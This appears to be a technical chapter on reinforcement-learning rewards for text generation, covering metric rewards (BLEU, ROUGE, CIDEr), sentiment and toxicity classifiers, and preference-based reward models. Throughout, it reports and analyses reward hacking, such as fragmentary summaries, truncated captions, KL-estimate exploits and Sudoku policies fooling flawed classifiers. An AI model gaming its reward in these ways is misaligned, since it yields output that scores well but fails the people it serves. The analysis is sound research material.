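The only correct sentence scores lowest on every measure. Its BLEU is zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference (many programs add a small constant to avoid this). BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where such errors partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, but a reward has to score one sentence at a time.

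### MIXER: from likelihood to reward

In Ranzato and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning from a random policy made no progress, because with a vocabulary of thousands of words, such a policy almost never produces text that matches the reference. Their method, MIXER, therefore starts with ordinary likelihood training, then extends reward-based training to a few more words of the text at a time.

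For headlines of up to 15 words, the model first trained on the likelihood loss alone for 20 passes through the data. For the next five passes, it sampled the last two words itself and learned them from the reward, while the likelihood loss trained the rest. The reward-trained portion then grew to the last four words, then the last six, and so on until it covered the whole headline. With a vocabulary of 6,828 words, there are about 47 million possible two-word endings but more than 10^57 possible headlines, so the search is far easier in the early stages.

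Ranzato and colleagues tried three tasks. For headline writing, they used about 179,000 news sentences with their headlines, and the reward was ROUGE-2, which rose from 13.01 to 16.22 on the test set. For German-to-English translation, they used about 153,000 subtitle sentences from TED talks, and BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73. For image captioning, they used about 80,000 training images, and BLEU rose from 27.8 to 29.16.

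The MIXER experiments included no human ratings, and scores on a second metric give some reason to doubt that training on ROUGE-2 improved the headlines. The likelihood-trained model had a BLEU of 8.16 on headlines. Training on BLEU raised this to 9.32, but training on ROUGE-2 lowered it to 5.80. Longer output may be the cause, because adding words never lowers recall but can lower BLEU's precision. The sample headlines are mixed in quality. For a report that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures, MIXER wrote that Greece "does not take radical measures", which presents a condition in the report as a fact.

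### Self-critical training: the greedy output as baseline

MIXER needed a small extra model to predict the expected reward. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, replaced it with a second caption from the same policy. One caption, y, comes from random sampling. The other, ŷ, is the greedy output, which takes the most probable word at every step, as the system would in use. The advantage is

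A(y) = r(y) − r(ŷ)

Training makes a sampled caption more probable only if it scores higher than the greedy caption, which is the one the system would currently give a user. The greedy caption doesn't depend on which sample the policy drew, so its score is a valid baseline.

Rennie and colleagues used CIDEr as their main reward. This caption metric gives more weight to distinctive phrases than to common ones. They trained on MSCOCO, which has 113,287 training images with five human captions each. CIDEr rose from 90.9 to 106.3 for the simplest model, and combining four stronger models raised the best result on the public leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7. BLEU, ROUGE-L and another metric, METEOR, also rose. They also found that MIXER's gradual schedule was unnecessary on this task, although they too began with likelihood training.

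CIDEr worked better as a reward than METEOR. Training on METEOR raised the METEOR score from 24.1 to 25.9, but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5 and BLEU from 28.6 to 25.3. All these metrics compare the output with the same human captions, so the model had learned something specific to how METEOR counts overlap.

The policy also learned to exploit a flaw in CIDEr, even though the version in use already had safeguards against gaming. The scorer initially left out the end-of-sentence marker, and captions that broke off with "with a" or "and a" accounted for most of the gain. Treating the marker as a word fixed the problem, because a caption that stops after "with a" then has an ending that appears in no human caption.

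Rennie and colleagues judged the new captions more accurate from looking at examples, but they didn't run a study with human raters.

### Google Translate's raters see no difference

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, did ask people to judge the translations. They trained their system on 36 million English-to-French sentence pairs and 5 million English-to-German pairs. After likelihood training had converged, they continued with a reward called GLEU, which pools all n-grams of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. GLEU suits single sentences better than BLEU because it doesn't drop to zero when the longer matches are missing. The paraphrase in the table above gets 0.19, though the sentence with the opposite meaning still gets 0.59.

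The policy generated 15 translations of each source sentence, and the baseline was their average reward, much as in GRPO. The objective also kept the likelihood loss, with a weight of 0.017, to stabilize training.

On French, the average BLEU of a single model rose from 38.95 to 39.92. On German it slipped from 24.67 to 24.60. The researchers then combined eight French models and had bilingual raters score 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect):

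| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, with reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The Google researchers offer three explanations: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what readers value. The data don't show which is right. The raters could tell better translations from worse ones, since they rated the neural systems well above the older one. Because of this result, the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

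Some of the BLEU gain could also be achieved with less compute, by having the program that picks the final translation correct for length and for untranslated source words. Without these corrections, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 32.0. With the best corrections for each model, it raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.2, about half as much.

### The summarizer with the best score and the worst prose

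The clearest comparison comes from Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, because they trained the same model with and without the likelihood loss and had people rate the results. They used 287,113 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with ROUGE-L as the reward and the self-critical baseline. The mixed version minimized

L = 0.9984·L_reward + 0.0016·L_likelihood

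Five raters each scored the summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well the summaries covered the important points.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model has the highest ROUGE scores and the lowest human ratings. One of its summaries, of an article about a Formula 1 race, starts well and then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood-only model's version scored 41.58.

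The F-score explains why fragments pay. If m words match, c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference, then F = 2m/(c + r). Adding one word that matches with probability p raises the expected score if

2(m + p)/(c + r + 1) > 2m/(c + r)

which simplifies to p > F/2. At an F-score of 0.39, an extra word is worth adding whenever it has about a one-in-five chance of extending the match. Words like "in" and "the" can easily have that chance, and the score takes no account of whether they form a sentence. ROUGE-2 was no safer as a reward. Paulus and colleagues tried it and got summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum length, often stopping in mid-sentence.

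The likelihood loss helps because it heavily penalizes word sequences that never appear in the reference summaries. Its weight is only 0.0016, but the reward term is multiplied by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is also small. If the sampled and greedy summaries differ by 0.05, the reward term outweighs the likelihood term by about 30 to 1, compared with about 600 to 1 from the weights alone. The likelihood term also always pushes the policy towards the reference, while the reward term changes sign from sample to sample. The likelihood loss plays a similar role to the KL penalty, but it keeps the policy near human-written texts instead of near an earlier copy of itself.

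The paper's abstract gives the ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and then says that human evaluation shows "our model" to produce better summaries, but the score belongs to the reward-only model and the good ratings to the mixed one. Raters scored the mixed model about 0.3 points higher on a ten-point scale than the model trained on likelihood alone, and the paper gives no error bars. The mixed model's summary of the Formula 1 article reads smoothly but wrongly describes Jenson Button as a team-mate in races where he wasn't one.

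People rated the output of two of these four systems. Google's system, which kept the likelihood loss throughout, improved on the metric but not in human ratings. The other system's ratings rose slightly when it was trained on the metric and the likelihood loss together, and fell sharply when it was trained on the metric alone. Google's result is consistent with the view that keeping the likelihood loss prevents harm, but it gives no evidence that keeping it turns metric gains into better text for readers. OpenAI's later work on summaries replaced ROUGE with a reward learned from human comparisons.

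### Does the reward cause the gain?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward causes the gains in BLEU. They trained a German-to-English system with a BLEU-based reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

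A constant reward can change the model even though it carries no information and its average gradient is zero. Suppose the policy gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and every sample gets a reward of 1. Nine times out of ten, the policy samples the likely word, and the update makes that word slightly more probable. One time in ten, it samples the other word, and the update lowers the likely word's probability by nine times as much. These changes cancel over many samples. But a translation model rarely has to continue the same partial sentence more than a few times during training, so in most cases only the small increases occur. Words that were already likely therefore become more likely whatever the reward, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. They suspect that this effect alone can improve BLEU.

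They also doubted that the reward could do much else. In simulations with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, 100,000 steps of training made the best token the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable. In their real system, when the most probable word was wrong, the right word was outside the top three about half the time.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that Choshen and colleagues had tested a case with little left to learn, because the reward came from the same data as the earlier training. They ran two versions of the experiment. When they used one collection of TED talk subtitles for both stages, reinforcement learning gained only about half a BLEU point. When they moved a model trained on other material to the TED talks, the reward mattered a great deal:

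| Training on the TED talks | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average reward as baseline | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five samples compared with each other | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on the reference translations | 29.38 |

The constant reward made the model's predictions peakier than any other setting did but didn't improve BLEU, so peakiness can't explain these gains. Part of the difference between the reward settings comes from negative advantages, which never occur when the reward is the raw BLEU score.

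This answers the objection for adaptation to new material, but not for the case that Choshen and colleagues tested, where the gains are small in both papers. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also measured success in BLEU, so their result shows that the reward raises BLEU but does not show whether readers would find the translations better. The last row of the table weakens the case for BLEU as a reward, because computing BLEU requires reference translations, and training on those directly worked better. Kiegeland and Kreutzer see the method as useful mainly where a system gets ratings but has no references.

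By then the case for BLEU rewards in translation had weakened. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) still reported a record result on Chinese-to-English translation, but warned that training was unstable. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on stronger systems.

### BLEUBERI: the same reward with a stronger model

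In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) revived BLEU for general instruction following, a task it seems unsuited to. They first checked whether BLEU agrees with people. For 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, they had other language models write reference answers and predicted that users would prefer the answer with the higher BLEU score. With five references, this was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 77.6% for a 27-billion-parameter reward model (75.6% in the paper's introduction) and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

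Agreement depended heavily on the reference. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement, while one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than judging by length. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English. The answer with the right language headings and the figure 6.1 billion scored 0.18, and the other scored 0.10. Both scores are low, but GRPO only requires the better answer to score higher.

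For training, the researchers took 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's BLEU was lowest, from a pool made up mostly of writing tasks, and ran GRPO for one pass. They compared BLEU with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with supervised fine-tuning on the references, and with random rewards. The figures are averages over four benchmarks of answer quality:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
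|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The random reward serves the same purpose as Choshen and colleagues' constant reward. Here it barely improves one model and harms the other, so the gain from BLEU does come from BLEU itself. Training with BLEU scores 1.3 to 2.4 points below training with the reward model on the Qwen models and slightly above it on Llama, where plain fine-tuning beats both. Chang and colleagues also report that human raters found the BLEU-trained models' answers as good as those of the models trained with the reward model. Google's system had failed its test with human raters, but those raters made a different comparison, between translations from before and after reinforcement learning.

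The biggest difference between the two periods is the starting model. Ranzato and colleagues' headline model was a small network that had learned English from news sentences and headlines. Qwen2.5-7B already writes fluently, so its samples should rarely contain strings like "In. And." that the reward could reinforce. When all the candidates are fluent, overlap with a good reference is more likely to reflect their content and format. The training was also short, a single pass over 5,000 prompts, and with a longer run the model might still learn to exploit the kind of loophole that Paulus and colleagues' model did.

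The earlier tasks also left less room for improvement, because the translation and summary models had already been trained to convergence on the same references that later supplied the reward. The Qwen models had not yet been trained as assistants, so they still had a lot to learn from the references about how to lay out and finish an answer. This fits Kiegeland and Kreutzer's finding that the reward helps most on unfamiliar material.

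A translation benchmark usually supplies one human translation of each sentence, and a good paraphrase of it can score zero. Chang and colleagues could generate more references with several strong models, but their main training runs used the single answer that came with each prompt, which a person had written in 45% of cases. BLEU still agreed poorly with preferences on mathematics, where two correct solutions can look quite different. A copy of the reference always gets the top score, so the policy cannot increase its reward by writing a better answer than the reference.

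## A classifier's probability as reward: film reviews and sentiment

A classifier is a network that learns from labelled examples to estimate the probability that a text belongs to some category, such as positive film reviews or toxic comments. Once trained, it can score any text without a reference text, which a score such as BLEU needs for every prompt. However, its estimates are unreliable for texts unlike the labelled examples, and reinforcement learning tends to produce such texts.

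### Training GPT-2 to praise films

An early tutorial for the TRL library, Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, trains the smallest GPT-2 model with PPO to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The tutorial uses IMDB, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. Before the PPO training, GPT-2 makes one pass through these reviews to learn their style, and the classifier, a small network called DistilBERT, learns to predict their labels.

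At each training step, the program takes the first two to seven tokens of a real review, and GPT-2 adds four to fifteen more. The classifier scores the opening and the continuation together. Once 256 texts have scores, PPO updates the policy in four passes over the batch. The KL penalty coefficient β starts at 0.2, and the program adjusts it to move the KL divergence towards 6. Most of the settings come from Ziegler and colleagues, who had used human judgments of sentiment.

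The classifier's last layer returns two numbers called logits, a for positive and b for negative. The usual next step turns them into a probability, p = e^a / (e^a + e^b). The tutorial skips that step and uses a itself as the reward. Its two test sentences show the difference (the last column follows from the formula):

| Text | Negative logit | Positive logit (the reward) | Probability of positive |
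|---|---|---|---|
| this movie was really bad!! | 2.34 | −2.73 | 0.006 |
| this movie was really good!! | −2.29 | 2.56 | 0.992 |

The model card for Hugging Face's *gpt2-imdb-pos* describes a GPT-2 model trained this way for 100 steps of 256 samples, and gives three examples. The rewards here can't be probabilities either, since they lie outside the range 0 to 1.

| Opening | Before training | Reward | After training | Reward |
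|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'd never seen a | heavier, woodier example of Victorian… | 3.30 | film of this caliber, and I think it's… | 4.16 |
| I love John's work | but I actually have to write… | −1.90 | and I hereby recommend this film… | 4.16 |
| I's a big struggle | to see anyone who acts in that way… | −1.60 | , but overall I'm happy with the changes… | 2.65 |

The remark about Victorian architecture scored 3.30 before any training, which is odd for a film classifier, though the card cuts the text short and the rest may contain praise. The two best scores after training, 4.1587 and 4.1592, belong to very different sentences, so this classifier's logits probably level off a little above 4.

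The tutorial's own run is slightly shorter, at 79 batches. On 16 randomly chosen openings, the mean reward rose from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48. If the two logits are roughly equal in size and opposite in sign, as in the test sentences, the classifier's probability that the median text is positive rose from about 25% to about 99%. After training, the mean was well below the median, so some continuations still scored badly. The tutorial used the same classifier for the reward and the evaluation, and nobody rated the texts.

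*An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, the training log published by Weights & Biases, shows a wide spread of mediocre reviews in the first ten steps and then a solid band of high rewards. According to the log, PPO had also exploited shortcuts in the code that generates text. A minimum length can allow this. The program estimates the KL divergence by averaging log(π/π_ref) over the sampled tokens. The true average can't be negative if the samples come from π, but a minimum length blocks the token that ends the text. Suppose the policy gives that token a probability of 0.99. The code then has to pick another token, to which the policy might give 0.005 and the reference model 0.5. The log ratio is −4.6, so at β = 0.2 the penalty becomes a bonus of 0.9. The tutorial avoids this by switching off the minimum length, along with the settings that exclude unlikely tokens.

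### Probability, log-probability or logit

The choice between a logit and a probability may look like a detail, but it changes what the policy learns. Under the optimum with a KL penalty, π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), the odds of one text against another are

π⋆(y_1)/π⋆(y_2) = π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2) · exp( (r(y_1) − r(y_2))/β )

Suppose a classifier gives two texts probabilities p_1 and p_2 of being positive. If the reward is the probability itself, r = p, the two rewards differ by at most 1, so training can change the odds of generating one text rather than the other by a factor of at most e^(1/β). If r = log p, the factor is (p_1/p_2)^(1/β), which has no upper limit as p_2 approaches 0 but stays small when both texts already score well. If r is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the factor is the ratio of the two values of p/(1 − p), raised to the power 1/β, which has no upper limit as p_2 approaches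 0 or p_1 approaches 1.

For texts that score 0.90 and 0.999, with β = 0.1, the factor is 2.7 if the reward is the probability, 2.8 if it is the log-probability and 3×10^20 if it is the log-odds. The log-odds are the difference between the two logits, a − b. The tutorial rewards only a, which is about half of that difference, so its factor would be nearer 2×10^10.

To see the effect on what a model writes, suppose that the reference model produces a pan (p = 0.01) half the time, mild praise (p = 0.90) 40% of the time, and a rave (p = 0.999) 10% of the time. The ideal policy then has these proportions:

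| Reward | β | Pan | Mild praise | Rave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability | 1 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Log-probability | 1 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Log-odds | 1 | under 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Probability | 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Log-probability | 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Log-odds | 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

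All three rewards can remove the negative reviews, but only the log-odds reward also removes the mild praise, and it does so at either setting of β. It puts most of the training pressure on the difference between 0.90 and 0.999, or between 0.999 and 0.9999, where the classifier's ranking is hardest to check. Confirming that texts scoring 0.999 are positive 999 times in 1,000 takes several thousand labelled texts with that score.

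The logit has an advantage early in training. If every sample scores between 0.001 and 0.01, a probability reward hardly distinguishes them and gives the policy little to learn from unless the trainer rescales the rewards. A logit separates them clearly, and so does a log-probability, which also levels off once the texts are good. A β chosen for one kind of reward does not carry over to another. At the tutorial's initial β of 0.2, its logit reward multiplies the odds of the "good" test sentence over the "bad" one by about 3×10^11, while a probability reward would multiply them by 138.

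### Conditioning the model on a label

With a log-probability reward and β = 1, exp(r/β) is simply p, and the optimum becomes

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y)·p(positive | y) / Z

where Z is the average of p over the reference model's texts, or the share of them that are positive. This is Bayes' rule. If the classifier is right, the ideal policy writes exactly what the reference model would write on the occasions when it happens to write something positive. It adds no extra enthusiasm, and mild praise stays more common than raves. The result is a special case of Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the KL penalty.

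At β = 0.1 the factor is p^10 instead of p. If ten independent judges each call a text positive with probability p, all ten do so with probability p^10, which is 35% for p = 0.90 and 99% for p = 0.999.

Sampling from this optimum doesn't require any training. A program can draw a text from the reference model, keep it with probability p^(1/β), and otherwise discard it and draw again. The texts it keeps follow π⋆ exactly. In the example above, it would need about two draws per text at β = 1 and about four at β = 0.1. Korbak and colleagues treat such filtering and reinforcement learning as two ways of approximating the same target. They argue that this separates specifying the wrong target from approximating the right one badly.

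The Bayesian reading also gives a way to judge how far a policy has moved from the reference model. Conditioning on a label that fits a fraction q of the reference model's texts produces a KL divergence of at most log(1/q). If half of the reviews are positive, this limit is 0.69. The tutorial's target is 6, which corresponds to keeping only one text in about 400. According to the tutorial, the run ends before the divergence has settled at the target. Its recommendation of a higher starting β suggests that the divergence was above 6. The policy could therefore move much further from the reference model than writing ordinary positive reviews requires.

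The equivalence is looser in practice. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain why the reward in some experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little help in choosing β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that stopping training early often restrains a policy about as well as an explicit penalty, but that the exact result probably doesn't hold in that case.

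### Negative reviews at different KL weights

A blog account from 2025 describes more than fifty GPT-2 runs on a similar task. One person did the runs and often changed several settings at once, so comparisons between them are rough. The classifier was the same DistilBERT network, but the reward was its probability. Most runs rewarded negative reviews, which was the harder direction because the classifier initially gave GPT-2's continuations of "This movie was really" an average probability of about 0.8 for positive sentiment and 0.2 for negative.

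| KL weight | Other changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | – | Mean reward rose by about 0.10 in 200 phases |
| 1.0 | Larger entropy bonus | Mean reward rose by about 0.65 in 200 phases |
| 0.75 | Also looser PPO clipping | Reached the stopping score of 0.92 in 147 phases |
| 0.5 | Also a still larger entropy bonus | Reached the stopping score of 0.92 in 90 phases |

A phase is one round of sampling followed by updates. The program rescaled rewards and advantages within each batch, so these weights aren't comparable with the tutorial's 0.2.

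At the two lowest weights, the top-scoring reviews repeated words like "awful", "terrible" and "bad" and scored above 0.99. A review with a more specific complaint, that the film felt rushed, scored 0.84. The person who ran the experiments interpreted this as reward hacking and judged 1.0 to be the better weight. But the top review at 1.0 also scored above 0.99 and was a similar string of complaints, so the samples only weakly support that judgment.

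The classifier was arguably right about these texts, since a review that says "awful" four times is certainly negative. Its training labels recorded only sentiment, so it was not trained to give repetitive reviews lower scores. Similarly, the instruction-following models obeyed every constraint but wrote worse recipes. The classifier did misjudge other texts, including one that scored 0.97 as a negative review even though it also said the reviewer loved the film.

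One run adjusted the KL weight automatically. As the weight rose from a low of 0.76, the mean reward dropped to 0.49 and positive reviews came back. Some of them opened with a complaint and turned to praise after a sentence or two. Adding coherence and variety to the reward failed, and the policy's score stayed near its starting level of 0.15 to 0.2.

The strangest texts came from runs that rewarded positive sentiment and copied the final score to every token position, instead of giving zero until the last token. The critic then had to predict the sum of the remaining copies, which at the start of a 50-token text is fifty times the score. Its estimates exploded, and after about 60 of the 200 phases the policies were writing nonsense. One text consisted almost entirely of "good", "one" and "to" and scored 0.95. Two jumbles of "BAD", "loved" and "Kyle" scored 0.01 and 0.89. In Korbak and colleagues'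 terms, the breakdown began as a failure of approximation. But the target was also wrong, since gibberish could score 0.95, and a better algorithm might have produced similar texts even without the critic's failure.

### The wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, gives a well-known second-hand account of a sentiment reward. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told the author that a team there had accidentally trained a GPT model too far against a positive-sentiment reward. According to the post, the team tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and the model's continuations always ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. As far as Christiano knew, the team never investigated further. The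 post includes no scores, samples or settings.

The formula for the optimum makes this story plausible. Suppose that one happy ending in a thousand is a wedding, and that the classifier gives weddings 0.999 and other happy endings 0.98. Weddings become the more common ending once exp(Δr/β) exceeds 999, where Δr is the difference in reward. This happens when β falls below 0.44 with a log-odds reward, but only when β falls below 0.003 with a probability reward. A slight preference in the classifier can therefore make every story end in a wedding if the reward is the log-odds, yet have almost no noticeable effect if the reward is the probability.

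A trainer who watches only the entropy of the next token could miss this kind of collapse. A comment on the forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* points out that the model's next-token probabilities might look as varied as usual, with many different events leading up to the wedding, even though every story ends there.

The cause of such behaviour is also easy to misjudge. The main example in *Mysteries of mode collapse* was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave nearly identical answers to many questions. The author attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but later added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had trained the model in another way.

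### Why an accurate classifier can fail

Developers usually test a classifier on texts like the ones it learned from, and its accuracy is an average over those texts. A type of text that makes up one in 10,000 examples can change this average by at most 0.01 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, the same type of text can become the main output. Suppose it makes up one in 10,000 of the reference model's texts, and the classifier wrongly gives it a reward of 1 while giving all other texts 0.1. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy writes it 45% of the time.

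Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, demonstrated the problem with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The model receives the first 36 to 80 numbers of a completed grid, read row by row, and has to write the rest. A classifier learns from examples to predict whether a grid is valid, and its probability serves as the reward. The researchers put a different flaw into the classifier's training data in each of three experiments:

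| Flaw in the training data | Accuracy on test data | Reward during training | Grids that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7, labelled valid | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number in the last nine | 99.9% | about 0.96 | 7% |
| All grids end in 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

In the experiment with wrong labels, the 500 bad examples were only 0.05% of a million, but they were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. In a test, the classifier accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. A model trained only to imitate the positive examples, including the 500 bad ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

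The experiment with repeated numbers had no wrong labels. Of the invalid grids, 99.9% had a repeat in the last nine numbers, so the classifier could score almost perfectly by checking for that repeat and ignoring the other rules of Sudoku. During the first 1,500 steps of training, 93% of the policy's grids without a repeat were invalid, yet they received an average reward of 0.98. Even the grids with a repeat received 0.67, so the shortcut can't be the classifier's only weakness.

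When every training grid ended in 1, the classifier had no information about other endings. It accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1 and 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in another number.

Pang and colleagues then found similar failures with real text. They trained a Chinese-to-English translation model with a classifier that predicts whether each word is free of errors. This reward scores every word separately, so it isn't a sequence-level reward, but the mechanism is the same. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as correct, and soon more than three quarters of the sampled translations contained one. BLEU never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning. In another run the model inserted "conduct" where it made no sense, and in a third it overused the phrase "in accordance with". Banning particular words would therefore be a weak defence, since the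 model can exploit different ones in a new run.

For summaries, the reward came from a classifier that checks whether a summary is faithful to a set of articles. The shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens. After reinforcement learning, over 90% of the model's summaries had at most two tokens. A summary with almost no content can hardly be unfaithful, so the high reward was defensible, but the summaries were useless.

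Another reward was BLEURT, a translation metric trained on human ratings of translations. Only 0.02% of the rated translations were highly repetitive, with repeats making up more than 40% of their three-word sequences. The BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5 during training on German-to-English translation. On long source texts, however, the output became more and more repetitive, and the highly repetitive translations averaged a BLEURT score of 42.7, against 42.3 for those with little repetition. The problem persisted even with a large KL penalty.

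In the Sudoku experiments, the researchers chose β to get the highest reward from the flawed classifier. That choice favours settings that exploit the flaw, so the results show how severe the exploitation can be, not how often it happens. The researchers make a similar reservation, and their models were small and specialized. One remedy they list is a penalty that can keep the policy near human-like text, though it also limits how much the policy can improve. Another is to have people label the policy's latest outputs and retrain the classifier on them. This corrects the classifier on the texts that fooled it, but it requires paying for new labels in every round, and for translation that means paying bilingual readers.

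### Toxicity classifiers

Developers have also rewarded models for avoiding insults, threats and other abuse. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained the smallest GPT-2 with PPO to write 20-token continuations of web text. Their classifier was trained on about 1.8 million online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. They describe the reward as negative for toxic text and positive for other text, so it can't be a plain probability. The baseline was the score of the greedy output, as in Rennie and colleagues' captioning work.

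To test the result, they generated 20 continuations of each prompt and scored them with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google.

| Prompts | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Average of the worst score per prompt | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Toxic | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 70% | 4% |
| Non-toxic | Average of the worst score per prompt | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Non-toxic | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 23% | 0.5% |

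Testing with a second classifier is better than testing with the one that supplied the reward. But the comments used to train the reward classifier also came from a Google unit, so the two classifiers may make some of the same mistakes. For texts of at most 20 tokens, the program adjusted β to aim for a KL divergence of 18, three times the target in the film-review tutorial.

Toxicity classifiers often wrongly treat any mention of a minority group as a sign of abuse. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) trace this to the training data. Many abusive comments target minorities and so often contain words like "gay" and "Muslim". Annotators who don't know African-American English also tend to mislabel it as toxic.

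Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. All four relied on the same kind of labelled data, though none used reinforcement learning. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. One method, which uses a classifier to steer each generated word, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority groups. With another method, stronger detoxification raised the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400. Human raters also found that the detoxified models often changed the subject when a prompt was in African-American English.

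*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) likewise found that classifiers flag tweets in African-American English more often, and that a language model trained on filtered data gets worse at modelling that dialect in particular. The model's responses to prompts in the dialect still scored as more toxic than its responses to other prompts.

A classifier used as a reward would have the same bias, and a small β would magnify it. Suppose the classifier gives a harmless sentence about a mosque a 0.60 probability of being non-toxic, and a similar sentence about a church 0.95. If the reward is the log of that probability, training at β = 1 makes the mosque sentence about 1.6 times rarer relative to the church sentence, and training at β = 0.1 makes it about 99 times rarer.

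Faal and colleagues tried to prevent this by training their classifier on six tasks at once. Besides toxicity, it had to predict the kind of abuse and whether a comment mentioned gender, religion, race or sexual orientation. A network that has to recognize mentions of religion should be less likely to confuse them with abuse. On prompts about different genders, races and religions, the trained model's output was less toxic than that of the competing methods for every group. But the comparison used only two measures, both of them toxicity scores, and a model could do well on both by changing the subject whenever a prompt mentioned a minority.

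## Rewards learned from human comparisons: OpenAI's continuations and summaries, 2019–2020

In two projects, OpenAI asked people which of several texts they preferred and trained a reward model to predict their choices. It used comparisons because the quality of a text is a matter of degree, which makes it harder to label by category, as is done to train toxicity and sentiment classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to stories and summaries in 2019, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) improved it for summaries.

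Reinforcement learning uses too many texts for people to score them all. Ziegler and colleagues used two million texts in each of their main training runs, while their largest collections of human choices had about 60,000 entries.

### Why people compare texts instead of marking them

An early version of Ziegler and colleagues' project asked labellers to score texts from 1 to 10. A score can carry more information than a choice between texts, but labellers found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently. Two good labellers could rank the texts in the same order and still use different parts of the scale. If most scores were 7 or 8, a labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training because labellers got used to the policy's newer texts and adjusted their standards.

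Having labellers choose between texts on the same screen avoids most of these problems. It doesn't matter whether a labeller is strict or generous, as long as they choose the better text. In the researchers' tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores.

### The Bradley–Terry model

PPO still needs a number for each text, so the reward model has to infer numbers from choices. The usual method comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Give every text a positive strength s, and let A beat B with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength:

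P(A preferred) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

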